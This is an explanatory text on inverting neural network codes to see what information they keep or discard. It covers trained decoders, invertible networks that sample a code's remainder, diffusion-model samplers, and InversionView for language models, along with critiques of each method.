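A decoder is trained on examples to reconstruct inputs from their codes, so it does not need a new search for each code. The decoder in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* minimises the squared difference between each original image and its reconstruction, and this loss determines how the reconstruction treats features that the code has lost.

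Suppose a code records that a digit is a 7 but not whether its ink is red or green, and the two colors are equally common. Their RGB values are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A decoder that always paints the 7 red has a squared error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, or 1 on average. One that paints it dark yellow, (0.5, 0.5, 0), has an error of 0.5 every time. This dark yellow gives the lowest average error, even though it appears in none of the images.

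A decoder minimizes squared error by returning the average of all natural images with the given code, weighted by how common they are. If the code has lost an object's exact position, the average contains the object at every possible position, and its edges blur. Blur is thus a sign of invariance, but it does not show which images were averaged. A dark yellow 7 could be the average of a red one and a green one, or a faithful copy of a dark yellow one. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), a longer paper on the search method, also warns that such an average may show a code's ambiguities less well than samples from the preimage.

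Blur can also come from a decoder that is too weak. One test is to train AlexNet's own layers together with the decoder to reconstruct images. This made reconstructions from the late layers much sharper, so the architecture can carry far more detail than the classifier's weights pass on. The difference between the two sets of reconstructions gives an estimate of how much information the network discards because it was trained to classify.

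The reverse error is to attribute to the code something the decoder supplied. The same researchers inverted HOG, a hand-designed summary of edge directions. They computed it from greyscale images, so it contained no colour, yet the decoder often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, using what it had learned about photographs. It left some areas grey, such as people, and occasionally used the wrong colour. Their experiment with the recoloured apple avoids this problem, because a decoder that relied only on such knowledge could not have distinguished a blue apple from a red one.

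That experiment also helps explain why the two methods disagree about colour. The decoder recovered colours from AlexNet's last layers, but the search of Mahendran and Vedaldi did not. The code probably represents colour weakly, so an image with the wrong colours still matches it fairly well, while a trained decoder can amplify the weak signal. If so, the network only suppresses colour, although the search makes it look discarded.

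### Separating a code from its remainder

Rombach and colleagues sample many images for one code. They start with an autoencoder. Its encoder E turns an image x into a list of numbers z̄ = E(x), and its decoder D turns z̄ back into an image. For photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, z̄ has 128 numbers, which should describe nearly everything a viewer would notice, including what Φ discards. The training loss for photographs compares images using the activations of a fixed network, instead of squared error, and also uses a second network trained to tell reconstructions from real images. The same autoencoder can be used for every layer and network under study, which makes comparisons between them fairer.

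The list z̄ also contains much of what is in z, the code under study. To isolate the rest, another network, t, uses z to turn z̄ into a remainder v = t(z̄|z) of the same length. For any given z, t is invertible, so z and v together determine z̄.

As in *i-RevNet*, each block of t splits its input into two halves, a and b. It replaces a with a · s(b, z) + m(b, z), where s and m are ordinary networks, and then changes b in the same way, using the new a. Undoing a step requires only a subtraction and a division. In most of the experiments, t has 20 such blocks.

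The remainder should contain nothing that z already reveals, so its distribution must be the same for every z. Rombach and colleagues make it a standard normal distribution, with density N. The rule for changing variables then gives the density that t assigns to z̄:

p(z̄|z) = N(t(z̄|z)) · |det ∂t/∂z̄|.

The determinant measures how much t stretches volumes near z̄. Training makes this density as high as possible for real images, which is the same as minimising the average of

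½‖t(z̄|z)‖² − log |det ∂t/∂z̄|,

apart from a constant. The first term pulls v towards zero. The second prevents t from achieving this by shrinking everything.

If z̄ is a single number, t could be (z̄ − m)/s, where m and s depend on z, and the loss is ½((z̄ − m)/s)² + ln s. Suppose that among images with a certain code, z̄ has a mean of m and a standard deviation of 2. The average loss is then 2 for s = 1, about 1.19 for s = 2 and about 1.51 for s = 4. The best s equals the actual spread, so t learns how much z̄ still varies once z is known. If z almost determines z̄, the spread is tiny and every v leads back to nearly the same image. (E adds a little noise to z̄, which keeps the spread above zero.)

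To show what a layer has discarded, an investigator computes the code z from a photograph, draws v at random from the standard normal distribution, and decodes the result as D(t⁻¹(v|z)). Each new v gives another image. For the 7 in red or green ink, about half the samples should be red and half green. A few will be intermediate shades, because a continuous map cannot split a normal distribution into two clusters. The code kept the information that stays constant across the samples and discarded the information that varies, assuming that both networks have learned their tasks perfectly.

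### Sorting the result into named factors

Judging the samples by eye gives no measurements, so Rombach and colleagues add a second invertible network, e. It rearranges z̄ into groups of numbers called factors, with one for each concept the investigator supplies and a residual factor for everything else. For faces, the concepts were hair colour, glasses, gender, beard, age and smiling.

As with the pairs for "smiling", both people in a pair for glasses wear them or neither does. The loss treats the two images' glasses entries as having a correlation of 0.9, and all other entries as independent. If a glasses entry has the value a in the first image and b in the second, the second image's entry adds ½(b − 0.9a)²/0.19 to the loss, where 0.19 is 1 − 0.9². For a = 1, this is about 0.03 if b = 1 and 9.5 if b = −1. An entry in any other group adds ½b², which is 0.5 in both cases. The network can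 therefore lower its loss by moving what the paired images share into the group for glasses.

Because e is invertible, an experimenter can also replace one group with the same group from another photograph and convert the result back into an edited image.

### What the samples showed

Rombach and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is how far the feature statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. They compared their samples with images from a 2016 type of decoder, which they rebuilt. This decoder uses the same kind of loss as their autoencoder to avoid the averaging that squared error causes, but it returns only one image per code. Both methods inverted AlexNet's codes for pictures of animals.

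| AlexNet layer | FID, sampled remainder | FID, older decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 23.6 | 25.2 |
| First fully connected layer | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| Second fully connected layer | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| Class scores | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| Class probabilities | 27.4 | 352.6 |

The older decoder was competitive up to the class scores but failed completely on the class probabilities. Photographs of one class often have almost the same probabilities, so the decoder probably had little information to tell them apart. Sampling supplies the details that the probabilities don't specify. But FID measures only whether the images look real as a group, so a generator that ignored the code and drew random animals could score just as well.

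Rombach and colleagues studied FaceNet, a network that gives photographs of the same person similar codes. For each of 100 photographs, they drew 250 samples from the codes of several layers. Variation among the samples grew roughly exponentially with depth. Pose varied more in samples from deeper layers, but glasses remained visible in samples from every layer.

This alone does not prove that the codes record glasses, since glasses may correlate with age or some other property that the codes do record. A second experiment tested this more directly by exchanging one named factor at a time and passing the edited face through FaceNet. The code was particularly sensitive to changes in gender and glasses. Rombach and colleagues infer that FaceNet may fail to recognise people who have put on glasses. The distances make this plausible but do not show whether the shift is large enough to prevent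 a match. The edits also do not isolate each factor perfectly. For example, changing the gender factor also changed hair length, so some of the apparent sensitivity to gender may be sensitivity to hair.

FaceNet was trained only on human faces, yet its codes also preserved some of the appearance of animals. When t and the autoencoder were trained on animal faces, even samples from the last layer resembled the original animal to some extent.

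Samples show the change during SqueezeNet's training on the randomly coloured digits. Rombach and colleagues arranged them in a grid, with one code for each row and one v for each column. After 4,000 steps, the background colour depended on the row and the digit on the column. After 36,000 steps, this was reversed.

They also compared a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs with one trained on copies in altered styles, which make texture a poor guide to the class. Samples generated from the ordinary version's codes for patches of pure texture showed whole objects of the matching class. When the experimenters removed an object's texture but left its shape, the samples became unrecognisable. The other version's codes produced recognisable objects from shapes and even from sketches. This agrees with other evidence that ordinary classifiers rely heavily on texture. The whole objects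 may not reflect what the code contained, though, because the images came from BigGAN, a generator of ImageNet-like pictures, which would tend to draw an object even if the code contained only information about fur.

In the last experiment, ResNet-101 correctly classified a photograph as a Siamese cat but classified an almost identical adversarial version as a mountain lion. To see how the error developed, Rombach and colleagues computed the remainder v of the original photograph and combined it with the adversarial image's code at successive layers. The decoded pictures changed gradually from a cat into a mountain lion. The change was strongest in layers where v accounted for most of the variation in z̄, and they conclude that growing invariance makes the network vulnerable. That is possible, but these are also the deeper layers, where a small disturbance has passed through more operations,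 so the correlation does not establish the cause.

### What the generator adds or misses

A feature can be constant across samples without being in the code. If most 7s in the images used to train t are red, most samples from the code of a 7 will be red too, even if the encoder ignores ink color. The same problem arose with HOG, but here the generator draws samples instead of producing averages.

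A feature can also vary across samples even though the code records it, because t, like a probe, may fail to extract the feature from z and so leave it in the remainder. The autoencoder also has only 128 numbers for a photograph, so it may be unable to redraw fine detail, and the samples then cannot show whether Φ kept that detail.

In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) took an encoder trained on ImageNet without labels and computed its codes for colour-coded maps of street scenes. A generator trained on ImageNet photographs reconstructed the maps poorly from these codes. They then trained another generator on such maps, leaving the encoder unchanged, and its reconstructions almost matched the originals. The codes had therefore contained the information, and the poor reconstructions were due to the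 first generator.

The named factors cover less than the samples do, because they include only concepts for which someone has collected pairs. Everything else goes into the residual group. Someone looking at samples from FaceNet could notice the glasses without having thought of them beforehand, but measuring sensitivity to glasses required a label for them. Samples are therefore better for discovering that a feature was kept or lost, and factors are better for measuring it.

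### Passing samples back through the encoder

The obvious check on a sample x̄ is to compute Φ(x̄) and compare it with z. If the codes differ clearly, x̄ is not in the preimage, and its differences from the original do not show what Φ discards. Suppose the code of a red 7 yields samples in both red and green. If Φ gives the green samples a different code from the red ones, then the encoder kept the ink colour and t failed to extract it.

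The loss for t does not include this comparison, and Rombach and colleagues do not report making it afterwards. Realistic images are no substitute for the comparison, since many of Teterwak and colleagues' reconstructions did not even keep the original class. Searching for an image with a matching code optimizes the match directly but easily produces unnatural images, while a trained generator stays close to natural images but may produce ones with a different code.

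### Whether two codes can have the same remainder

The experiment on the attacked cat kept v fixed while the code changed. This assumes that a given v means the same thing for every code, but the loss does not require it. Let R(z) be a rotation that may differ from one code to another, and replace t with

t′(z̄|z) = R(z) · t(z̄|z).

Rotations and reflections change neither the length of v nor any volume, so both terms of the loss stay the same. The loss therefore does not favor t over t′.

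Suppose the remainder is a single number, the hue of the ink, and there are only two codes, equally common. One version of t sets v equal to the hue for both codes. Another sets v equal to the hue for the first code and to minus the hue for the second. If the hue follows a standard normal distribution, both versions produce the same distribution of samples for each code. But if an experimenter holds v at 1 and switches from the first code to the second, the hue stays at 1 in the first version and changes to −1 in the second.

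The choice affects comparisons between codes, but not samples from one code. Some of the change from cat to mountain lion could in principle come from an arbitrary difference in how t uses v for the two codes. In practice, t may well use v consistently across codes. On the coloured digits, late in training, the background colour stayed the same down each column of the grid, where only the code changed. This result is encouraging, but it does not guarantee the same consistency for photographs.

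The measured shares of variation have the same weakness, because Rombach and colleagues hold v fixed, vary the code and record how much each factor changes. In the example with two codes, using the second version of t would lead this method to attribute all the variation in hue to the code, although the code contains no information about hue. If t and the factors are otherwise exact, the method can only overstate the code's share. For each code, the best prediction of the hue is its average over all v. The variance of these averages cannot exceed the average of the variances at fixed v, which the method measures. The 2.76% for background colour late in training is therefore an upper limit on how much of the colour the code could predict in this sense, and the 38.44% early in training may be too high.

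It is safer to draw many values of v for each code and compare the two sets of pictures. Bordes and colleagues repeated the attack experiment in roughly this way, with fresh samples from each code. Attacking a picture of a dog turned the samples into lions for a network trained on labels. For two networks trained without labels, the samples remained dogs until the attack was visible.

### Diffusion models as samplers

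Later methods replace the autoencoder and t with a single diffusion model, which learns to predict the noise in an image and generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. Kansy and colleagues explain that if the model also receives the code z, it learns an approximation of ∇ log p(x|z). A search for matching images lacks this gradient, and the diffusion model can learn it without access to the encoder's weights.

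Bordes and colleagues used this approach to examine encoders trained without labels. Training teaches these encoders to match different crops and recolourings of a picture, but it compares them at the output of a few extra layers, called the projector, which users normally remove. Samples from the code before the projector kept the size and pose of an animal, the colours of the background, and whether the picture was in greyscale. Samples from the projector's output varied much more. Most of the invariance was therefore in the projector, although many researchers had assumed that the code users keep also loses these differences. Samples from the code of a network trained on labels varied much more in background and object style than samples from the label-free encoders' code before the projector.

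To check that the samples matched the original code, Bordes and colleagues ranked 50,000 photographs by how close their codes were to each sample's code. The photograph that supplied the original code should rank first. Its average rank was between 1.00 and 1.16 for the encoders trained without labels, and 5.65 for the one trained with them. They suggest that labels draw the codes of a class together, so a small error is enough to change which photograph is nearest. A rank of 1 means only that no other photograph is closer, so it is a weaker result than a small distance. For two encoders they also measured distances, and the samples' codes were closer to the original code than any training photograph's code was.

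Kansy and colleagues applied a diffusion model to face recognition. Given one identity code, the model generates images of what looks like the same person with different poses, expressions, lighting and backgrounds. Their sampler uses a technique called guidance, which predicts the noise at each step with and without the code and exaggerates the difference by a factor s. Raising s makes the samples follow the code more closely but reduces their diversity. The variation among samples therefore depends on s as well as on the encoder's invariance, so comparisons between encoders need to use at least the same s.

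Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, conditioned a large pretrained diffusion model on codes from the last layer before pooling in each of three classifiers. At that layer, the code still has a separate list of numbers for each region of the image. They passed the samples back through the classifiers and compared the resulting codes with the originals region by region. The median cosine similarity was 0.40 for ResNet-50, 0.57 for SwinV2 and 0.61 for ConvNeXt, where 1 means the same direction. The classifiers gave the samples the same top class as the original photograph 63%, 81% and 76% of the time, respectively.

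Samples from the two newer networks also resembled the originals more closely in colour and detail. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this mainly to the networks' codes. However, the ResNet-50 samples matched their codes less well, so the generator may have missed details in the code.

When Neukirch and colleagues conditioned the model on pooled codes instead, the similarity fell to between 0.09 and 0.18. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it used the regional codes, which the generator had not received. But the classifiers compute their answers from the pooled code, and only 18% to 23% of the samples kept the original's top class, so the pooled codes cannot have matched well either. Image quality alone would not have revealed this problem, since the FID was between 26 and 36, which they call acceptable.

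Agreement on the class is a lenient test. When the researchers gave the diffusion model only the name of a class, ResNet-50 assigned 68% of the resulting images to that class, slightly more than the 63% agreement for samples based on its codes.

### Sampling prompts within a tolerance

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, include this check in a method for language models. They look for inputs whose codes lie within a chosen distance ε of the original code. A small decoder, trained to reproduce inputs from their codes, generates new texts, and added randomness makes them more varied. The original model then processes each text to check whether its code is within ε of the original.

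In one experiment, a small transformer received strings such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:" and had to report how many times the letter after the bar appears before the bar, here eight. Huang and colleagues examined an input in which the letter after the bar was g and the count was three. At the position just after the bar, near the end of the first layer, texts within the tolerance had the same letter and the same count. At the colon, one layer later, they still had the same count, but the letter could be c or m instead of g. The model had copied the count forward and largely dropped the letter, which was no longer needed for the answer. Replacing activations confirmed that the answer depended on this route.

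The result depends on the tolerance ε. Language models usually give different prompts different codes, so a tolerance of zero would leave only the original text. Huang and colleagues adjust ε until the accepted texts share a recognisable concept. This makes the samples easier to interpret, but it lets the investigator's expectations influence what appears to be lost.

Checking each sample ensures that it belongs to the chosen set, but the samples may still leave out part of that set. If the decoder never produced texts with a different letter, the letter would seem to be in the code even if it were not. Huang and colleagues argue that training discourages such gaps, because the decoder would have a high loss on the missing texts. They also enumerated the possible inputs in one case study, and elsewhere wrote texts that contradicted their interpretation and found that all of them lay outside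 the tolerance. There are too many possible photographs to enumerate, but the second test also works for images. If every sample from a face's code shows a face with glasses, an experimenter can remove the glasses from the original photograph and see whether the code changes.
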